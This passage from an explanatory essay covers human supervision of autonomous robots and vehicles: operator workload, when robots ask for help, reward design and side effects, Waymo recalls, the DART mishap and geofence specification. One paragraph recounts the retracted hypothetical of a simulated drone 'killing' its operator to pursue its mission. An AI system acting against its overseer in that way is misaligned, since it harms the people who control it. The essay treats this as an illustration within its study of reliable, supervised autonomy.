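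The formula explains why people want to adjust how much they specify. A more detailed instruction usually takes longer to give, which lowers fan-out. A less detailed one can raise it, but only if the robot doesn't stop sooner and need more help. If a vague order takes 10 seconds to give and the robot gets stuck after 40, fan-out drops to five.

Oberacker and colleagues measured the same quantity the other way up. Their "robot attention demand" is the share of time a robot needs its operator:

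attention demand = interaction / (interaction + neglect).

Fan-out is one divided by attention demand. In the quarry, the robots ran without teleoperation or troubleshooting 86 percent of the time, which puts attention demand at 14 percent and fan-out at about seven. Yet the operator was busy 78.2 percent of the time with only four robots. Teleoperation took 31.4 percent of her time, troubleshooting took 19.5 percent, and monitoring, which the formula leaves out, took 27.3 percent. If monitoring is counted, each robot took almost a fifth of her time, and five would have taken nearly all of it.

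The broken rock detector accounts for some of that load, but Oberacker and colleagues still think 78 percent is too high for longer missions, because the operator needs spare attention for failures. They suggest adding a second person to steer, and they aim to have two or three operators run about ten robots.

Fan-out also leaves out the time robots spend waiting, because it assumes that they need help one at a time, at convenient moments, and that the operator always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included the time that simulated drones spent waiting while the operator dealt with another drone, reminded herself of the situation or failed to notice that they needed her. Their estimate of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67 percent, enough to reduce seven robots to two. Most of the drop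 came from the operator's failures to notice.

Adjusting plans too often also causes problems. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had people supervise a simulated team of different uncrewed vehicles, with software that prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised workload and made the whole team perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts or kept forcing their own new plans also did badly. In a later experiment, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) let people change the planner's priorities during the mission. Those who could combine several priorities were more aware of the situation and had more spare mental capacity than those limited to one at a time, but their missions went no better. Adjustment may therefore help more by keeping the operator informed than by improving the plan.

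A person can get past this limit by instructing robots in groups. If a 30-second order directs ten robots, and they can work for 180 seconds, the same formula gives seven groups, or seventy robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied DARPA field exercises in which one person commanded a swarm of about 100 ground robots and drones through tactics that work much like plays. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. The commander belonged to the team that had built the system, so a newcomer would probably have managed fewer robots.

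### When the robot should ask

The robot could ease the operator's work by telling her when it needs more detail. It has to ask often enough to avoid serious mistakes, without asking more than she can answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for setting this balance in robots that plan with a language model.

Given an instruction, the model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. These numbers are unreliable on their own, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so KnowNo first checks them on calibration cases, example situations where a person has marked the right answer. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means the model gave the right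 answer low confidence.

Suppose the operator has 19 calibration cases and will accept an error rate of 10 percent. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number

(19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Suppose she asks it to check "the pump by the tank", and the model gives P-12 a confidence of 0.48, P-21 0.41, and the other options a combined 0.11. Only P-12 and P-21 reach 0.3, so the robot asks which of the two she means. If the model had given P-12 a confidence of 0.85, P-12 would have been the only option left, and the robot would have set off without asking.

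The rule works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the order. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the 18th smallest old score, so the right option is on the robot's list at least 90 percent of the time. If it is the only option listed, the robot acts on it, and if there are others, the operator picks it out. The guarantee does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues tried an older model that was biased towards certain answer letters, the method still met its target, but the robot asked for help more often. For plans of several steps, they score the whole sequence by the step where the model was least confident in the right answer, which extends the guarantee to the complete task.

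The method was tested on real robot arms that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. In the table, "simple ranking" adds options from most to least likely until their confidences add up to a set total.

| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
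| | Simple ranking | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple ranking | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking made a large difference, and KnowNo reached the same share of correct plans with fewer questions than simple ranking needed. In the sorting test, though, the robot still needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials. If the operator's thirty robots asked at that rate on their 120 trips a shift, she would get a question about every four minutes. These tests deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so a real plant should produce fewer questions.

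### What the guarantee covers

The promised rate is an average over many cases, so the operator can't use it to determine whether tonight's instruction is one of the 10 percent. It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, and a small set can be unrepresentative by chance. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, about one in a hundred sets of 19 cases would leave the true rate below 70 percent instead of 90. With the 400 cases they collected, that 70 percent threshold rises to about 86 percent. Labelling 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones, which is a reasonable effort for a robot that will work in the same place for years.

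The guarantee also assumes that the operator answers correctly, that the text given to the model lists the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the step it has chosen. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen experiments, where the robot picked a correct plan 87 percent of the time, above its target of 85 percent, but completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

The ranking argument fails in unfamiliar settings. Suppose the operator collects her calibration cases during normal running, and then the plant shuts down for repairs. Scaffolding hides the pump labels, contractors have parked pumps on trolleys, and people use "the tank" for a temporary one by the gate. The new cases differ in kind from the old ones, so their scores needn't be equally likely to fall in each of the 20 places. The right option might be kept half the time instead of nine times in ten, and she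 couldn't tell from the calculation. The guarantee therefore no longer holds in new settings, where a robot most needs to ask. She can collect fresh cases during the shutdown, but the robot would work the first few nights without them.

Later methods mostly try to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the model worked examples that explain why people chose one plan over another, which helps it distinguish ambiguous instructions from clear ones. Mullen and Manocha (2024) add an estimate of whether the robot can perform each option, so that it doesn't ask about impossible ones. *Introspective Planning* still gets its guarantee from the same kind of calibration, however, so it too depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

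### When the robot notices that something is wrong

A robot can get some warning of an unfamiliar setting by comparing what happens with what it expected. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a robot that simulates its task many times before it starts. From the results, the robot estimates how confident it should be of meeting the operator's requirement, such as finishing within 60 seconds, and reports this on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

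Repeating the full simulation continuously would take too much computing, so during the task the robot uses a quicker check called the surprise index. The index is the total probability of all the outcomes that were less likely, according to the simulation, than the robot's latest measurement. It is near 1 for an ordinary measurement and near 0 for an extraordinary one. The robot calculates the index separately for each quantity its designers chose to monitor, such as its position along each axis, and takes the lowest value. If that value falls below a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present position and reports its new confidence.

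Suppose the pump robot was predicted to be 40 metres down the track after a minute but has covered only 25, because rain has softened the gravel. If results less likely than this one had a total probability of 2 percent, the index is 0.02. That is below a threshold of 0.05, so the robot reruns its simulations and tells the operator that its confidence of getting home by six has dropped from "good" to "bad". She can drop two pumps from the list or draw it a route along the tarmac. If the ground is firmer than expected, the robot can report that too, and she can leave it alone for longer.

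Conlon and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with a real robot, and found that the index responded to unexpected measurements. They also gave a small demonstration with a human supervisor. Choosing the threshold involves a compromise, since a high one wastes computing time on harmless surprises and a low one lets the robot's confidence go out of date. The method also cannot detect mistakes that produce no surprise. A robot that has gone to P-12 by mistake finds the road, the pump and the dry seal just as it predicted, so its confidence stays high.

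### Whether changing levels confuses people

Critics of this view worry that the operator will lose track of which mode the robot is in. If the robot follows the path she sets exactly in the morning but treats it as a suggestion in the afternoon, she may give it an instruction meant for the other mode.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The same two digits could set either the autopilot's descent angle or its rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had entered 33 for an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in the other mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep as they wanted. An operator with thirty robots, each at one of several levels, has far more to remember than these trained pilots, who had two modes.

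Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent with four digits, so the two instructions no longer looked alike. Supporters of adjustable control can use the same remedy. An operator who reads the back brief "I will follow your line and stop if it is blocked" can see what her instruction means in the current mode without remembering the mode's name. This only works if the robot's report is accurate. In the quarry, Husky kept taking measurements while a software fault labelled it as planning or idle for nearly 90 percent of the mission.

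Who makes the change also matters. Miller and Parasuraman prefer systems in which the operator decides how much work to hand over and when, because she is less likely to be surprised by her own changes. The capture-the-flag results are mildly reassuring, since people who could switch freely between plays and waypoints did better than people restricted to one of them, though it took a little more effort. However, they controlled only a few simple robots, and their mistakes did not hurt anyone.

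Letting a robot change its own level of autonomy is harder to justify, but a complete ban would stop it from slowing down or asking for help. A sensible compromise is to let the robot reduce its autonomy at any time but let only the operator increase it. Under that rule, the vehicle with the wounded soldier would have had to wait at the fallen tree until its message got through, unless the commander had told it beforehand what to do without a communications link.

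## What goes wrong when the machine chooses the route

A route chosen by a machine can go wrong in at least five ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| What goes wrong | On the pump robot's round |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal at a cost nobody listed | It takes a short cut under the windows where the night crew sleeps |
| The robot cannot perceive the hazard | It rates a film of oil on the tarmac as ordinary wet ground |
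| The world has changed since the order | A crew has dug a trench across the north road |
| The robot's estimate of its own state is wrong | It is ten metres closer to the solvent store than its software calculates |
| The route suits one robot but not the fleet or the people nearby | All thirty robots use the main gate just as the day shift arrives |

Human-drawn routes can fail in most of these ways too, as Summerland Trail showed. The dispute is about which failures become more likely when nobody checks the route first.

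### A short cut through a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a box of dressings from the stores to the operating theatres. Route A is 80 metres long, including 20 metres through a ward where patients are asleep. Route B goes round the ward and is 130 metres long. The operator has specified only that the distance should be short, so the planner chooses Route A.

She can discourage this by adding an extra cost, p, for every metre in the ward. Route A then costs 80 + 20p and route B still costs 130, so the robot goes round only if

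80 + 20p > 130, which means p > 2.5.

If she sets p at 2, each metre in the ward counts three times as much as a metre of corridor. Route A's weighted total is then 120, and the robot still drives past the beds. At p = 3 the total rises to 140, and the robot goes around the ward.

The threshold of 2.5 is the detour's 50 extra metres divided by the 20 metres of ward, so it depends on the building and not on how much the patients mind. If building work lengthens route B to 180 metres, the threshold doubles to 5, and a penalty of 3 fails, as the penalty for the solvent store did.

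*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the term "negative side effect" for harm that a robot's objective ignores. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the robot's score depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase and may break it to save a single step. More generally, an objective that covers only one part of a large environment implies indifference to everything else.

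Nobody can list every object a robot shouldn't damage, so the paper suggests penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings. Choosing the baseline for measuring that change is difficult. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot also loses points when a nurse moves a trolley, and it might try to stop her. A better baseline is how the room would have been if the robot had done nothing.

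Later researchers made this more precise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise a robot for making situations unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in how well the robot could achieve a set of other goals. Both methods would penalise breaking a vase, which nobody can restore, but they might not penalise waking a patient, because an hour later the ward looks just as it did before and the robot can still do all its other jobs. Much of what people dislike about a robot's route is temporary, so these methods suit breakages better than the hospital problem.

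A well-known but hypothetical story about a military drone has the same structure. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a simulated drone that "killed" its operator for getting in the way of its mission. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction from the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The story illustrates Amodei and colleagues' argument, but it is not evidence of how often real machines fail this way.

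### Treating the objective as evidence

A robot normally maximises the reward its designer wrote, which is a score for good behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well where she tested it. For each objective she might really have had, w, the robot estimates how likely she would have been to write the reward it received:

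P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the test environment, as measured by w, and β is how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives a probability for each possible w.

Suppose the hospital's operator tested the robot on a floor that had only corridors. On that floor, the cost of a metre in the ward makes no difference to any route. She would have been satisfied with "keep the distance short" whether she privately thought the extra cost should be 0 or 20, so her silence about wards gives the robot no information. It has to fall back on what it assumed before. If it considers four values equally likely, the two routes compare like this:

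| True extra cost per metre of ward | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 130 |
| 1 | 100 | 130 |
| 5 | 180 | 130 |
| 20 | 480 | 130 |
| Average | 210 | 130 |

The robot goes round the ward, although nobody told it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule than averaging over the plausible objectives. They planned for the worst one, which also favours B here. But if the operator had tested the robot on a floor with a ward, watched it drive past the beds and left the reward unchanged, the robot would have had some evidence that she didn't mind.

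The researchers tested this on simulated maps of grass and dirt, then added lava, which had not appeared on any map the designer used. A robot that followed the written reward literally would cross the lava, while one that allowed for the possibility that the designer had overlooked something tended to avoid it.

The method can make the robot too cautious. New flooring is as unfamiliar to it as lava, so if every route includes something new, planning for the worst may keep it from moving at all. The robot must also be able to tell a ward from a corridor. If its map shows only walls and floor, it has no separate penalty for entering a ward to be uncertain about.

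Several papers propose ways to give the robot better evidence of what its designer wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each test environment and then combines them, so she doesn't have to find one formula that works everywhere. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the software chooses questions to ask the designer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) looks for environments that would expose a flaw in the current reward. In the hospital, such a tool might show the operator a floor with a ward before the robot reached one.

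*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot can infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. If people have used a room for years and a vase in it is still whole, they have presumably been walking round it. A hospital robot might similarly infer that porters avoid going through a ward if the wheel marks from their trolleys all go round it.

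These methods still depend on what the robot assumes at the start. The four values in the table were arbitrary. A robot that considered only 0 and 1 would have taken route A, because that route's average cost would have been 90. A language model might supply better starting assumptions.

### Roadworks with too low a priority

A robotaxi passenger specifies only a destination. The company that runs the car specifies everything else, including the maps, the limits and the weather in which it may drive, so the company is the operator. The best-documented cases come from Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, because it has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

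NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, the software did assign a cost to entering a construction zone, but it was too low, like the extra cost of 2 in the hospital ward.

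In May, a Waymo carrying a couple drove through a construction zone while police chased it. Elliot Slade, one of the passengers, recalled warning signs and flashing lights, and told CBS News that the car "sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

A fuller specification would very probably have prevented the Phoenix cases. The closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could have marked them on its maps as keep-out zones. Passengers could hardly have done this, and a passenger who chose the freeway route at home might well have drawn it through the closed ramp.

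Waymo changed the priorities, improved recognition of construction zones and had the new software on every affected car by 29 June, but the problem continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One of the November cars tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly on the shoulder. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company then stopped using freeways everywhere, in effect making them one large keep-out zone. This should prevent more of these incidents, but passengers crossing the city now have a slower ride.

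More detailed instructions would have helped less with school buses, because Waymo already knew the law and the fault lay in how its software applied it. US traffic law generally requires drivers to wait while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. If those features were responsible, a rule meant as a courtesy overrode one meant to protect children. The fault may not be fixed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished updating the cars. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

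### Flooded roads

In the most serious floodwater case, the car detected the danger, even though a camera can't see how deep water is. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at a lower speed. A creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

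The car was empty, so nobody was hurt and no passenger had chosen the destination. A hard constraint against entering water of unknown depth would have kept the car out if the software had obeyed it. The report doesn't explain why the software only slowed the car. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another driver may hit the car from behind, so the software may have been weighing the two dangers.

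Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary measure, it changed its maps and restricted driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. The restrictions depended on the company's information about the weather. In Atlanta a month later, the streets flooded before the official warning went out, and Rachael Knudsen spent two and a half hours on what should have been a 20-minute ride. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her Waymo got stuck three times.

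First the car tried to pull over for safety, which was sensible, but it ended up in a flooded church car park and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it hadn't detected the water or had badly misjudged it. Finally it came to a flooded road under a bridge. Other cars were getting through on the left, where the water was shallower, but the Waymo took the right-hand lane and got stuck again.

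A more detailed request from Knudsen would probably not have prevented this. If she had planned her route before leaving, she would have planned it for dry streets, and a car that followed it exactly could have met the same water. Someone who knew which underpasses flood could have told the car to avoid them, but a route doesn't normally specify lanes, so the car could still have made its last mistake. A rule against entering floodwater wouldn't have worked at the second stop if the car hadn't noticed the water. The remedy in that case is to improve the sensor or suspend service. Waymo suspended service, and within days it had done so in six cities.

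### A turn into a police operation

At about 3:40 one morning in late November 2025, a Waymo self-driving taxi carrying a passenger drove through a Los Angeles junction where police were arresting a suspect after chasing a stolen vehicle. Waymo said the car had found one street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an open one that other cars were using, according to ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025). The police said the car hadn't affected the arrest, and Waymo said it was in the area for about 15 seconds, according to *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene* (2025).

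The car looked for another way round, as the pump robot does when it meets a parked van. The planner treated the police car and the van alike, as a closed stretch of road. But a van blocks only the ground it stands on, while a police car across a street usually means that people should keep away from the whole area.

The passenger could not have known about the arrest. A fixed route would have kept the car out of the next street but left it parked in front of the police vehicles, which isn't obviously safer. Waymo could have prevented the turn with a general rule, such as going back the way it came when police have closed a road. A live warning from the police would also help, and *Driverless cars can now get citations* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that California will let local officials use geofences in emergencies.

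A self-driving car that follows police directions can still lose track of them. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars had a collision at a junction. The car had been following an officer's directions when something hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had updated the software by 6 November. More instructions from the passenger would not have helped, because the officer had already given the correct instruction.

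### DART and the satellite it hit

The DART spacecraft (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) is a clear case of a robot with a wrong estimate of its own state. NASA launched it on 15 April 2005 to find an old military satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap* describes a planned 24-hour mission with an approach to within five metres. Less than 11 hours after launch, DART had used up its fuel and bumped into the satellite. The collision left MUBLCOM in a slightly higher orbit but did not significantly damage it.

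The software kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with measurements. If the two differed by too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the measurements. But the satellite navigation receiver's speed readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, so every restart brought the error back. Satellite Today (2006) reports that the logic for weighing estimates against measurements was also wrong, and that engineers had changed it without proper testing.

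DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second when it hit the satellite. Its software estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. That velocity error of 1.8 metres per second was enough to add 108 metres to the position error every minute.

DART's trouble came from a wrong estimate of its position, not from too short a specification. It couldn't receive commands after launch, so its operators had to load all its instructions beforehand. More detail about the route would not have helped, because the software would have followed it from the wrong place. A 20-metre keep-out zone around MUBLCOM would also have failed, because the software's estimate put DART well outside it. Enlarging the zone, as Perseverance does, works only if the robot estimates the size of its error realistically.

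A rule that didn't rely on position, such as backing away if the fuel ran down much faster than planned, might also have helped. So might a radio link for commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* records that ground staff noticed navigation problems during the first eight hours. They had time to act but couldn't send the spacecraft commands.

It is hard to be sure either would have been enough. According to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*, Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters there was "not one single cause". In a summary quoted by Cowing (2006) in *NASA Finally (Sort of) Releases DART Failure Report*, NASA also blames an inexperienced design team that rejected expert advice. The full report is not public because it contains information covered by US arms-export rules, so outsiders can't check how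 much each error contributed.

### Routes that suit one vehicle

A route that would be best for one robot alone can delay everyone when many robots choose it. Suppose ten hospital robots set off at the same moment for the floor above. The lift takes one minute and carries one robot at a time, while the ramp takes six minutes and has room for all of them. Each robot plans as if the lift were free, so all ten take it. The last robot arrives after ten minutes, and the average is 5.5. If five had taken the ramp, the average would have been 4.5 minutes and the last would have arrived after six. A nurse waiting for the lift behind the robots would also have waited half as long.

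Each robot's choice was reasonable by itself, so no operator could prevent this by giving one robot a better instruction. Someone has to set rules for the whole fleet, such as allowing no more than five robots to queue for the lift.

Cars that share software can also make the same mistake together. On 18 May, seven Waymos misread roadworks in the same way, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do on one day. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions Waymo cars that halted in the middle of San Francisco's streets during a power cut, and at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis that stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city. Stopping is often the best choice for a single car whose software can't handle a situation, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block a road to ambulances.

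Even one car's cautious driving can cause trouble. On 18 November 2026, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. For the car's own safety, this was a better result than San Antonio's, and a rule against entering floodwater would have produced the same result. The specification would have needed a second rule, about where to wait, to keep the car from holding up the drivers behind it.

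### Why the accident figures don't settle it

Waymo publishes a good deal of safety data, and the results are favourable. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data.

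But human drivers choose their own routes too, so comparing them with Waymos doesn't show whether a Waymo would do better or worse on a route that someone had fixed for it.

They also leave out most of the failures described here. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, so a count of injuries would miss them all. The recall reports describe such incidents but don't give the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a rate. In May, Waymo claimed half a million trips a week. At that pace it would have made about 2.9 million trips in those 40 days, which gives a rough estimate of one closed-lane incident per 260,000 trips. Since many trips never touch a freeway, the rate for those that do must be higher.

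California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in a year and includes data on takeovers by safety drivers. Drivers take over for technical failures and other concerns, so a total would combine takeovers caused by bad routes with those caused by faulty brakes.

Differences in terrain also make it hard to compare prescribed routes with those the machine chooses. Companies tend to prescribe a route where the ground is easy and well mapped, as for a shuttle bus on a campus. On Mars, however, people drew Perseverance's path where the ground was worst. A simple comparison would make prescribed routes look too good in the first case and too bad in the second.

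A fair test would use the same vehicles on the same trips in the same weather, and randomly assign each vehicle to follow a fixed route or choose its own. The researchers would have to count crashes, entries into closed or flooded roads, calls for help and blocked lanes. They would also have to count the trips that vehicles on fixed routes failed to finish, because otherwise a vehicle that never set out would rank as the safest.

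Such a test would be large but possible. Suppose one trip in 100,000 goes wrong when the car chooses the route, and setting the route in advance would halve that rate. By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 4.7 million trips in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo would take about 19 weeks to make that many. But nobody could draw millions of routes by hand, so the company would have to let its software pick each route before departure and then keep the car to it. The test would therefore measure the effect of replanning during the trip rather than the effect of human judgement.

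The chemical plant is a better place to test human judgement, because its robots repeat the same few trips and the operator could draw each route once. If one trip in 500 goes wrong, the test would need about 23,500 trips in each group, by the same calculation. Thirty robots working three shifts a day would complete them in a little over four months.

Companies could start recording in their incident reports whether the vehicle was still on its original route. In Los Angeles the car had just turned away from a blocked street, so replanning clearly played a part. The recall report doesn't include this information for the seven cars that drove between the cones on 18 May.

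## Writing limits that mean what the operator intends

An operator who lets the machine choose its route relies on her limits to rule out the routes she would object to. Each limit has to mean what she thinks it means, and together the limits have to cover everything that matters. She can express them in several forms, from a shape on a map to a sentence such as "stay away from people who are eating". More expressive forms let her state more of what she wants, but they make mistakes harder to spot.

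### Shapes on a map

ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* describes fences shaped as circles or as polygons with up to 70 points. The operator marks each one as an area to stay inside or outside. If the chemical plant also had a drone, its operator could draw an inclusion polygon around the site and an exclusion polygon around the solvent store. A circle would suit the store less well, because ArduPilot recommends a radius of at least 30 metres. A circle that size covers more than 2,800 square metres and could also keep the drone away from the road beside the store.

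Software can misread even a polygon. A MAVLink fence is a list of corners, each stored with the number of corners in its polygon. Eight corners marked "4" make two four-sided zones, but if they are marked "8" they make a single zone, which may include the road between two buildings. In a 2025 forum question, *How to upload a complex fence (multiple polygons)*, a user reports that sending several polygons one after another didn't work and that the protocol's documentation hadn't helped.

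Combining shapes also causes confusion. Suppose the operator draws one keep-in zone around the east block and another around the yard, meaning that the drone may fly in either. ArduPilot allows flight only where all the keep-in zones overlap, so if these two don't touch, the drone has nowhere to fly. But the same page calls the permitted area in its example picture a "union" of two fences, which normally means anywhere in either. An operator who read only that part could easily draw the wrong fence.

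MAVLink also stores the fence separately from the mission, and the operator uploads each one separately. A drone can therefore carry tonight's mission with a fence she drew last week, before the painters put up their scaffolding, so she has to check the version of each.

Many limits also depend on height. The operator might let the drone pass over the store at 60 metres but not at 20. But QGroundControl, a program for planning drone flights, reads only a latitude and a longitude for each corner of a fence, and ArduPilot's altitude limit is a separate setting. A fence drawn this way around the store therefore keeps the drone out at every height.

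Official drone zones in Europe carry more information. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, says in its *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024) that EU rules require each country to publish its zones, including when they apply, in a common digital format. Italy's file gives each zone's volume of airspace, period of validity, rules and any contact for access, according to D-Flight's *UAS Geographic Zones available in the standard community format*. Drone software has to be updated when the format changes. The Swiss data model (Imoberdorf and Poli, 2025), for example, moved from an older EUROCAE standard to the 2024 one in March 2025.

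A height also needs a reference point. MAVLink accepts heights above the take-off point, above sea level or above the ground below the drone. Suppose the plant stands 200 metres above sea level and the operator sets a ceiling of 120 metres. If the ceiling is measured from the take-off point, the drone has only 60 metres of air above a nearby 60-metre hill. If it is measured from the ground, the ceiling rises with the hill. If it is measured from sea level, the ceiling is 80 metres underground at the plant, so the drone has no permitted height there.

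### Corridors

An operator can list where a robot may go instead of where it must not. DARPA did this in the desert races by setting a width for each stretch of road. *Constrained Robot Autonomy Language* (Fay, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the robot maker Boston Dynamics, describes a more detailed version that divides a route into segments. Each segment has a goal region, which the robot's centre must typically enter before it moves on to the next segment, and a constraint region, which it must not leave on the way. Each segment also has a suggested path, which the robot can leave to avoid an obstacle.

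Intermediate goal regions can be large because the robot only has to pass through them, but the last one is small so that the robot stops in the right place. A narrow constraint region makes the robot pass closer to obstacles than a wide one, which lets it keep well clear.

A region can also limit which way the robot faces. In one of the application's examples, a legged robot goes down stairs backwards to leave room for its shins, but the corridor leading to the stairs is too narrow to turn in. If the constraint region covers the whole corridor and fixes which way the robot faces, the robot has to turn round before entering the corridor.

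Each segment can have its own speed limits and penalties, which apply only while the robot is on that segment. Because the regions overlap, an operator who attaches a walking-pace limit to the segment beside the painters may find the robot already close to their ladders while it is still finishing the previous, faster segment. A limit that must hold everywhere has to be a global constraint, which the application also allows.

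Corridors make forgotten hazards less dangerous. If the operator sets only keep-out zones, the robot may go anywhere she hasn't forbidden, so she has to know about every hazard on the site. A corridor confines the robot to a set route, so she only has to know about the hazards inside it. In a plant measuring 400 by 300 metres, a corridor to the pump 300 metres long and 4 metres wide reduces the area she has to inspect from 120,000 square metres to 1,200. But if a van blocks the north road, the robot can't take the south track unless someone has drawn a corridor there too.

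In the patent application, software can draw the regions itself from a map the robot recorded while a person drove it around. That saves work, but the operator may never look at the regions. The application also isn't evidence that a product works this way, or works well.

### When a hard limit turns soft

Operators can also set limits on areas of the robot's map. ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software, does this with a keep-out filter, and VDA 5050, a standard for warehouse vehicles, does it with zones. Both let an operator forbid an area or penalise routes through it. As in the pump example, the first is a hard constraint and the second a soft one, but software can blur the difference.

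Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, propose a system that calculates its map from camera pictures. For each pixel, a vision model estimates how likely it is to show grass, a tree, a sidewalk and so on. The software multiplies each probability by the operator's cost for that label and adds up the results. Suppose grass costs 1 and a tree costs 100. A pixel that is 90 percent likely to be grass and 10 percent likely to be a tree then costs

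0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9.

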